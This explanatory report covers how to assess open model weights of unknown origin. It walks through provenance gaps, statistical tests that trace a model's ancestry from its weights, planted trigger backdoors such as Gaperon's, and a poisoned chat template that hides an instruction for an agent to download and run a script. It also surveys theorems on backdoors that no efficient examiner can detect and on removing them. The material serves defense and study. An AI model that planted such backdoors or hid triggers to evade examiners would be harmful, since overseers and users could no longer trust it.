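# Assessing the safety of model weights whose origin and training are unknown

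## What is missing when a model has no known origin

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how the model responds to a text. Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download them, run them, train them further and upload the result under another name, with or without saying where it came from. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing weights.

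A model's provenance is the record of who made it, which earlier model it was built from, what data was used and what steps were followed. Organizations that get a model from a vendor or a public repository often receive little or none of this record. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives this as the reason IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded years of work on inspecting models after training.

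### The anonymous 7B model

Suppose a team finds a chat model with 7 billion weights on an anonymous account. The model is free and answers well, and the team wants to give it access to their source code and email. A bad model with that access could leak private messages or add a flaw to a program, so the team must decide whether to trust it before connecting it.

The team has a folder of files. Qwen2.5-7B, a documented model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an idea of the usual contents. *Qwen2.5-7B Files*, a listing in the documentation of the software library PaddleNLP, shows four weight files of 3.3 to 3.7 GB each, which make up nearly the whole download, along with a 680-byte configuration file, some megabytes of tokenizer files and a 3.7 KB README. Software uses the configuration file to build the right architecture for the weights. The tokenizer cuts text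 into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. A chat model also comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into one string of text with markers for who is speaking. The template is poor evidence of origin, since Hugging Face's documentation shows two models that share the parent Mistral-7B but use different formats.

On Hugging Face, a model's README serves as its model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a good card covers the training settings, datasets, test results and limitations, and has a field for the parent model or models. But Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". The uploader fills in the parent field, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parentage.

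Suppose the anonymous model card has two paragraphs of praise and names no parent model. The team then lacks the training data, the sequence of training steps, the earlier versions of the weights, any record of safety tests, and a person to ask. Even a full card would contain only the uploader's claims. Thakur and Khoury (2026) review the usual substitutes for this information in *Training Leaves Traces* and find each inadequate. With a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes, the team could recognize an exact copy of a known model, but altering a single weight changes the code. A watermark helps only if the developer added one before release. The team therefore has only the files themselves to examine.

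### How a model comes to exist, and what each step leaves behind

Before training, a program fills a model's weights with random values, which depend on a starting number called the seed. The untrained model produces gibberish, but its output is less random than one would expect. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 random sequences to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At the longest sequence length, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences, compared with 0.002% if all tokens were equally likely. With another seed, a different token led. The preference was far weaker in a small Llama-type model, where the leading token was below 0.1%. The researchers also trained a model on web text and found that its internal responses still correlated slightly with those of its own untrained version,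 more than the responses of a model from another seed did, although the two sets of correlations overlapped.

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the random starting weights and the order of the data both leave small statistical patterns in the finished model's text. In its experiments, which ran to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in their starting weights became harder to tell apart by their text as training went on.

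Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, for instance to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. It can change the weights very little. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of weights by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-2-7b, scored 0.9998 against the original. Quantization, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, makes the numbers less exact but preserves their pattern. A copy of Mistral-7B quantized to 4.4 GB scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

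A merge needs no training. Someone blends the weights of two or more models of the same shape, much like taking a weighted average. Monarch-7B, for example, combines three fine-tuned models in the published proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so it retains part of each parent's weights.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" without copying its weights. If the student starts from fresh random weights, an examiner will find no trace of the teacher in them, however similar the two models' answers are, so Thakur and Khoury count such a pair as unrelated. Distillation can still pass on traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, researchers had a teacher with a preference for owls generate only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers acquired the preference, even after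 the researchers had removed every reference to it. This happened only when the teacher and student had the same base model, or base models matched in behavior. A model's descent therefore affects which traits it can pick up from other models' outputs, as well as which traits it inherits.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular input or condition, called the trigger, is present. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines a harmless backdoor that developers deliberately planted in Gaperon, their family of English-French models. Given an English prompt, the model normally continues in English. If the prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", it continues in French, and another mock-Latin phrase makes it continue in German. The attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that activate the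 backdoor, reaches 99%.

Someone who tried Gaperon on a thousand ordinary English prompts would have no reason to suspect that it contains a planted trigger. A search of the weights would not find a separate module for the trigger either, because earlier work that Antoun and colleagues build on found that it redirects the components that already handle French and German. Planting a trigger does not always work. The training text of another model family, Apertus, included 50 conversations, repeated twice, that tied a trigger to German replies. In early tests the released models did not react to it reliably, and Antoun and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples.

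A trigger can also be a topic or a manner of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by text about Harry Potter written in an obsessive tone. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether any would reveal the backdoor. Only one was related to it, a plain question about a book title that would not have triggered it.

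Some conditional faults were not planted by anyone. Reese and colleagues report that models learn false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these "natural" trojans like planted ones. Finding a trigger therefore reveals a danger but does not prove that someone sabotaged the model.

### Four questions that people run together

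Asking whether the anonymous model is "safe" mixes up at least four questions:

1. From which models does it descend?
2. What did its makers train it on?
3. Does it hide a behavior?
4. Is the file itself safe to open?

Answering one of these questions seldom settles another. Even if the team proves that its model descends from a respected company's model, anybody could have downloaded the original, added a backdoor by fine-tuning and uploaded the result. Microsoft researchers did something similar to test a backdoor scanner. They inserted backdoors into open models of 270 million to 14 billion weights and ran the scanner on both the clean and the altered versions. The two versions of each model have the same ancestor, so a sound test of descent would give the same result for both. A known ancestor is still useful because it can serve as a reference model, a model of known origin that the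 team can compare with the suspect one to see what has changed.

Identifying the model's ancestor helps only partly with the training data. If the ancestor's developers published their data, the team knows what went into the early stages, but not what the anonymous uploader added later. The owl experiment suggests that even seeing the added data might not be enough, because a reader of that experiment's training data would find only numbers. "Subliminal Learning", which reports the experiment, concludes that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and data come from, as well as how models behave.

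The safety of the file is mostly a matter of ordinary computer security. Düzgün's scan of the 3.27 million repositories found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The malicious content was outside the weights, in altered chat templates and, in some files, in a program appended after the weights, where the loading software never reads. Düzgün's tool could rebuild clean files without changing the weights. Two other risks are easier to avoid. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) explains that some repositories contain Python code that runs on the user's machine if the user allows it at loading. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends storing weights in the safetensors format instead of pickle, which is older and less safe.

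One of Düzgün's cases shows why the team should treat the questions separately. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the chat template inserted an instruction, hidden from the user, for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To someone who saw only inputs and outputs, this would look just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is much simpler to fix because the team can read and replace the template. Similarly, the team can't use the count of five malicious files in 3.27 million repositories to estimate how many models hide a behavior in their weights, because the scan did not test for that.

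### Access and error rates

An examiner with white-box access can read a model's weights, all 7 billion of them for the anonymous model, and follow its internal activity, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, say 1,000 prompts and their replies. Microsoft's scanner requires white-box access, which the team has for the model it downloaded. The team may have only black-box access to a commercial model it suspects was the teacher.

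Research on model origins often reports a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that two models began from independent random weights. Models can count as independent even if they had the same training data or one was distilled from the other. One of the paper's tests shuffles a model's internal units in ways that don't change its output. If the original pair is more alike than all of 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. This doesn't mean there is a 99% probability that the models are related. A team that compared its model with 100 unrelated ones and counted any p-value up to 0.01 as a match should expect about one false match.

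The false-positive rate is the share of clean or unrelated models that a test wrongly flags. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but a test with a true rate of nearly 3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty, even if all the pairs were independent. When backdoors are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged models are clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that caught every backdoor and had a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about eleven models in 1,000, ten of them clean.

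AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Among Bin Adil and Aamir's 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs, the lowest related pair scored 0.94 and the highest unrelated pair 0.66, so the AUROC was 1.0. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, the examiner must still choose the score at which to flag a pair as related.

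### How the kinds of evidence differ in strength

Theorems have the widest scope because they cover every model that meets their assumptions. Some of them limit what any assessment can establish, such as proofs that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. The best evidence that one model descends from another comes from comparing their weights, which can give an exact p-value if the examiner has the right reference model. Comparing outputs requires less access but gives weaker evidence, because shared data or distillation can also make two models behave alike. It is similarly hard to infer that a model was trained on a particular text, because it may have learned the content from quotations elsewhere.

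For hidden behavior, much depends on trials in which one group plants backdoors in some models and another group tries to find them without being told which models have them. These trials yield real error rates, but only for the kinds of backdoors that were planted. In IARPA's program, weight analysis was quick and worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that activates a backdoor, took more computing, but Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They still consider large language models an unsolved problem. Audits of behavior can uncover things that nobody thought to plant in a trial, but they depend on the auditors' ingenuity. Surveys of repositories and past disputes over origin show how often something goes wrong, but they give the team little information about the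 particular model it is assessing.

Finding a backdoor is also stronger evidence than failing to find one. If the team finds a phrase that makes the model forward email to a stranger, anyone with the files can enter the phrase and confirm the behavior. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how often the same search has missed backdoors that were present.

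## What theory says can and cannot be detected

### What clean prompts can prove

Suppose the team sends the anonymous 7B model 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with any reply. If the model misbehaves on a share p of prompts like these, the chance that n independent prompts all get clean replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 10,000 clean replies, the bound is 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean replies.

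The bound holds only for prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and an attacker's trigger comes from a different source. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10²⁵ possible sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. Even if each of the 10,000 test prompts consisted of 1,000 random tokens, the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about 10⁻¹⁸.

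An ordinary test suite therefore measures how often the model fails for people who don't know the trigger. A backdoor can satisfy the 0.03% bound and still fire almost every time someone uses the trigger, as Gaperon's does. Making the suite a thousand times larger only raises the chance of hitting the trigger to 10⁻¹⁵.

These odds assume blind guessing, and an examiner who has the weights may do better. The model has to detect its trigger, so the weights may contain information that can guide a search for it. Practical scanners depend on this. Theorists have asked whether an attacker can remove the examiner's advantage.

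### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings an attacker can plant a backdoor that cannot be detected. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out a tiny change to any application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve it. Because the key works on every input, it gives the attacker more than a fixed trigger phrase like Gaperon's would.

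Such a backdoor is undetectable, in their definition, if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and it fails if it does at most negligibly better than a coin toss. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient algorithm with black-box access fails, and white-box undetectable if those with white-box access fail too.

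The black-box theorem covers every procedure for training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. In the proof, the backdoor's trigger is a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who found any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, however the tester chooses which inputs to try. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help, because old signatures can't be used to forge new ones.

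An examiner with access to the weights could have good reason to suspect a backdoor but no way to demonstrate it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check inside the network, so someone who studied the weights might notice it, but even that person could not find an input that triggers it.

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 theorems prove it only for small classes of models. One theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units, where the hidden layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which is also the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar result covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes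 the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

In both cases the attacker follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers that go into the hidden layer, giving them a hidden regularity. Someone with an efficient detector for the finished models could take any list of numbers, run the normal training on top of it, and use the detector to learn whether the list had the regularity. That would solve the lattice or sparse PCA problem, so if the problem is hard, no such detector can exist. The argument holds even if the examiner has all the training data.

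Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the cosine result a proof of concept, since training normally changes the random starting weights. The key is also hard to keep secret, because anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can backdoor any other input. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make the more basic objection that the backdoor's value is unclear, because anyone without the key can efficiently find input changes that outperform those of the key's holder.

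There is no general guarantee that fine-tuning, or training the model a little more, will remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves, without relying on cryptography, that every network has an equivalent of similar size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent (the standard training method) doesn't change at all. However, weights that never moved would look very strange to anyone who tried to fine-tune the network, and the theorem doesn't claim that such a network would pass for a normal one.

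### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, however they are trained, if the developer obfuscates the model afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. The theorem assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

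This guarantee applies only to models that behave identically, and a clean model and a backdoored one do not. The proof therefore shows that an observer cannot tell whether any key for the backdoor exists. If none exists, the backdoor can never be triggered, so the two models behave identically and the guarantee applies. To cover language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a method of steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text, so that the trigger can go unnoticed in a prompt.

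This theorem holds only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies would want to do so to protect trade secrets and private training data, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this kind of obfuscation is still far from practical. If the anonymous 7B model arrived in obfuscated form, it would stand out immediately, because there is currently no population of honest obfuscated models for it to blend in with.

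Another construction hides a backdoor in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, by building cryptographic functions directly into the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient search can find an input that activates this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. Much as with the signature check, an examiner may be able to see that something is there but cannot activate it.

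*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why it is so hard to extend the one-layer theorems to deep networks. First, the honest weights in those theorems come from a known random distribution, so there is an exact standard for what a clean model looks like. Second, a change to one layer of a deep network also affects all the later layers. Both of these 2026 papers turn to image classifiers that are already trained. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the guarantees in this recent line of work as computational or empirical, and an empirical guarantee means only that the defenses tried did not work.

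Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee that backdoors in deep networks are hard to detect, but only for a restricted architecture. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values. For these networks, even an algorithm with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the advantage is at most about 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

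The backdoor is unusual because it lets the trainer change an input a great deal and still get almost the same output. An attacker could use this to evade a detection system. In a small experiment with pictures of clothing, the researchers altered an image of an ankle boot, and the network placed the altered image much closer to the original than it placed another random boot.

Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer differs from everyone else only in knowing a secret for producing them. The flaw an examiner would look for in the weights is therefore equally present in clean models. An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove they made the model, and anyone could check the proof with two queries.

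None of these theorems covers an ordinary chat model, a transformer whose weights have all changed in training and which its developer publishes without obfuscation. For such models, the theorems show neither that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with the weights, nor that a sufficiently good examiner would always find one.

### When detection is possible

So far the examiner has had to judge a model without knowing which input might be the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which a defender monitors the model in use and has to flag the trigger when it appears.

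They describe this as a game. The attacker picks a clean function that answers yes or no, along with a source of inputs. One input is drawn at random from the source to be the trigger. The attacker must then produce a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a small share ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which case applies.

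Detection depends on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose it, they could call a function with an odd exception "clean" and the same function without the exception "backdoored", and the backdoored function would contain nothing unusual for the defender to detect.

Christiano and colleagues found that a defender with unlimited computing time has a chance of failure equal, up to a constant factor, to ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions, and at worst one half. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no.

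At 16 bits per weight, the 7B model's weights take up 112 billion bits, and the VC dimension can't be larger than the number of bits. Suppose the model answers yes or no to random five-token inputs, and the backdoor changes its answer to one of the 10²⁵ possible inputs. The VC dimension multiplied by the fraction of inputs changed is then at most about 10⁻¹⁴, so by this rough calculation a defender with unlimited time would almost never fail.

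The defender learns a new function from a random sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. The samples are small enough that at least four in five contain none of the inputs that the attacker changed, so most of the relearned functions don't pick up the backdoor. However, the learning procedure in this proof takes exponential time, so it can't be used on any real model.

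If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, the same voting method gives an efficient defense. Defense is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 30 tests deep applies to about one input in a billion, so an attacker who wants to affect very few inputs could use one. But in a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once and treat the input as suspicious if it reaches a very deep leaf.

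Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense, because the defender looks at how the function arrives at its answer. They also give an example that casts doubt on finding backdoors by watching for unusual internal activity. A logical formula differs from a clean one on exactly one input, yet every combination of signals reaching any of its components occurs with a probability of at least 1/8 on random inputs. A monitor that checked each component separately would detect nothing unusual.

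If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in general Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, noticeably better than chance, even with the complete circuit and the input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that records of how a function was produced might make detection possible. In their construction, one secret number from the building process would make the trigger easy to spot, but a team examining a model of unknown origin has no such records.

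### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

The 2022 paper already contained a simple version, in which the user runs the classifier on several noisy copies of an input and averages the answers, so that a small malicious change has little effect. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the attacker's change is smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a bigger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere around a chosen input, so that all the noisy copies give the wrong answer.

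Their alternative is to avoid asking the model about the suspicious input. Suppose a program adds and subtracts, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and asks for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The first is 67, and the second is −17, which wraps around to 83. The program then adds 67 and 83 to get 50. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of error, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors rare, even if the program's direct answer to 20 + 30 is wrong.

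The trick works because addition relates the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for prediction tasks whose answers are also related across inputs. Suppose the correct prediction is close to a weighted sum of n features, as a simple estimate of house prices might be. The user draws a line through the input, queries the model at two random points on the line and extrapolates to the input, then repeats this and takes the median. An attacker can't have corrupted most such points without ruining the model's general accuracy, which the user can check. The method needs no new labeled data, while training a new model would take at least on the order of n labeled examples.

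Extrapolation loses precision because it magnifies small errors. With 1,000 features, the basic theorem guarantees a prediction to within 1 unit only if the model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The loss of precision can be far greater for tasks where the correct answer is close to a more complicated polynomial.

Another theorem shows how a defender can use a suspect model to build an entire clean one. It applies to functions of many yes/no inputs that break down into a limited number of strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength on trustworthy data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the attacker's choice of model has almost no effect on the final one.

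The user doesn't have to trust the model for these guarantees to hold, but does have to trust that the correct answers have the required structure. This assumption is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also proved that for tasks with no structure, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting a similar number of labeled examples, so the user may as well train a new model. Replies to email are not known to follow a weighted sum or a short list of patterns, so the team can't use these theorems to clean its chat model. The researchers call their results preliminary and leave broader families of tasks to future work. Experiments that try to remove backdoors from real language models don't come with such proofs.

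### Worst cases and likely cases

The impossibility theorems assume an attacker who knows cryptography well and builds a model specifically so that its backdoor can't be detected. If their assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can determine, for every possible model, whether it is clean. The theorems don't establish how hard it is to find a backdoor that someone planted in a more ordinary way.

The ordinary way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. The attacker does not set the weights directly, and nothing in normal training pushes them to look like those of a clean model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, given the statistical defenses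 that already existed in 2022. But defenses that work on poisoned models in the laboratory may not work against real attacks, since Hughes and colleagues consider research on data poisoning out of step with the real threats.

The team may also have the suspect model's direct ancestor as a reference model, which the examiner in the white-box theorems lacks. That examiner compares the suspect model with what honest training would typically produce. By comparing it with its ancestor, the team would see that something had changed, even if no efficient test could reveal what the change does.

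Suppose the team puts the chance of an ordinary poisoned backdoor at 1 in 100 and the chance of a cryptographic one at 1 in 10,000. They run a scanner that catches 90% of ordinary backdoors, and it finds nothing. The chance of an ordinary backdoor drops to about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a cryptographic one stays at about 1 in 10,000. It would stay there even if the scanner caught every ordinary backdoor.

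## Comparing weights to find a model's ancestors

The anonymous model's card names no parent, so the team has to look for one in the files. The configuration file can narrow the search, but it can't identify the parent on its own. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral build their models from the same components, as Cisco notes in announcing its Model Provenance Kit, a free tool for tracing models. Models that different companies trained from scratch can even have identical architectures. The weights are far more distinctive than the architecture.

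### Why a child's weights resemble its parent's

Two long lists of random numbers that average zero are almost always close to perpendicular. For lists of n numbers, the cosine similarity is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.0002 for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Models initialized from different random seeds therefore start with nearly perpendicular weights, and training doesn't make the weights similar, even on the same data. A hidden unit (one of the thousands of detectors inside a layer) that responds to dates might be number 7 in one model and number 2,000 in another, because training doesn't favor any position.

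Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and adjusts them. If the total adjustment is r times the size of the original weights and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between parent and child is 1/√(1 + r²). The similarity of 0.9998 between Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b and its parent corresponds to an adjustment of about 2%. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that a child also mostly keeps the order of its parent's hidden units, so all models fine-tuned from one base share the same order.

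Differences in weights accumulate over generations of fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) measured the distance between the weights of every pair of models in a family of 21, some of which were fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models. The distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child steps between the two models.

Unrelated models don't always score zero. Thakur and Khoury measured a cosine similarity of 0.089 between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, and 0.158 between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. An examiner therefore needs to know how high unrelated pairs score on the same measure, or use a test with a built-in baseline.

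### An exact test for one pair of models

Suppose the team suspects its model descends from Llama-2-7B. The null hypothesis in the test by Zhu and colleagues is that the two models started from independent random weights. The test takes everything else about the training as given, including the data, so similar training data can't by itself produce a low p-value.

The test makes use of a symmetry in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In a Llama-type model, each hidden unit i has two lists of incoming weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and one list of outgoing weights, dᵢ. For an input x, the layer's output is

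Σᵢ dᵢ · σ(gᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Since the output is a sum over the units, their order makes no difference. Swapping units 1 and 2, together with all their weights, changes the file but not what the model does.

The order of the units makes no difference to training either. All orders of the random starting weights are equally likely, and the usual training algorithms apply the same rule to every unit, so training from a shuffled start would produce the same model with its units shuffled. Meta was therefore equally likely to end up with any shuffled copy of Llama-2-7B. If the suspect model is independent, the real Llama-2-7B is equally likely to take any place when it and the shuffled copies are ranked by similarity to the suspect, which makes the p-value exact.

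Only one of the two models has to meet these assumptions. The team can rely on them for Llama-2-7B, so the p-value will be valid whatever the anonymous uploader did. The assumptions would fail if Meta had used an unusual training method, such as one that gave each unit a different learning rate based on its position.

With 99 shuffled copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and a p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching the hidden units of the two models. The table shows an invented layer with four units and two incoming weights per unit.

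| Hidden unit | Reference model | Fine-tuned copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1.1) | (0.8, 0.5) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1.0, 0.2) | (0.2, −1.0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.1, −0.9) | (0.3, 0.9) |

The examiner computes the cosine similarity between every row of the reference model and every row of the other model, then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The fine-tuned copy's rows match reference rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. The unrelated model's rows match reference rows 3, 1, 4 and 2. Each of these rows is fairly similar to its match, but none is in the same position.

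Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order is preserved. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. For the copy, every d is zero and the correlation is 1. For the unrelated model, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so Σd² is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0.

If the models are independent, all 24 possible orders are equally likely. Only one of them has a correlation of 1, so the copy's p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Thirteen of the 24 have a correlation of 0 or more, so the unrelated model's p-value is 0.54. Real layers are much more informative. An MLP layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, and an independent model's correlation would typically be about 0.01 above or below zero. Even a correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value below one in a million.

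Llama-2-7B has 32 such layers. Shuffling the units of one layer doesn't affect the others, so if the models are independent, the 32 p-values are independent of each other. Fisher's method combines them by adding their logarithms. For L layers, −2 Σ ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. Two toy layers with p-values of 1/24 give a statistic of 12.7 and a combined p-value of 0.013.

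Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It found all 69 pairs with a common origin, each with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. The p-values of the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A version that compared the units' activity on random text, instead of their weights, did equally well. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was related to Llama-2-70B.

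The signal lasts through extensive further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, was trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor Llama-2-7B, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2. The test still gave the lowest p-value the computer could represent.

To check whether shared data causes false matches, the researchers trained two models with the same 7B architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values from the weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, so the test found no sign of a relationship. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so this control covers only the early part of such a run, but the argument from shuffled copies doesn't depend on how long training lasts.

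### Models with a different architecture

Developers sometimes make a smaller model by removing layers or hidden units from a larger one. The two models then have different numbers of units, so the examiner has no common order to check the matching against. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues devised a second test, which matches the units once using the activity that the g weights produce on a set of texts, and again using the activity from the u weights. The two matchings should pair up the same units if the models are related, and have little in common if they are not.

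This test doesn't give exact p-values because it relies on a conjecture about which rearrangements leave a model's output unchanged. Its results still behaved much like p-values, since they were roughly evenly spread for the 141 independent pairs and practically zero for all the related ones. In the control with shared data, one of the four results was 0.027. This isn't alarming, because at least one of four true p-values would be that low about 10% of the time.

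The second test can also trace individual parts of a model. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably supplied the smaller one's 28. The smaller model kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units in a layer, apparently chosen from across the layer. For architectures without paired g and u weights, such as GPT-2, the researchers first trained a small Llama-type layer to imitate the original layer and then tested the imitation. The result was about 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, but 0.36 for GPT-2 and the original GPT, which OpenAI trained separately.

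When someone has assembled a model from several sources, testing its parts separately can reveal differences that a single score for the whole model would hide. For example, some of StripedHyena-Nous-7B's layers came from Mistral-7B. When Zhu and colleagues compared individual matrices in the first block of the two models, they found a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one attention matrix and 0.72 for one MLP matrix.

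### Fingerprints for searching many candidates

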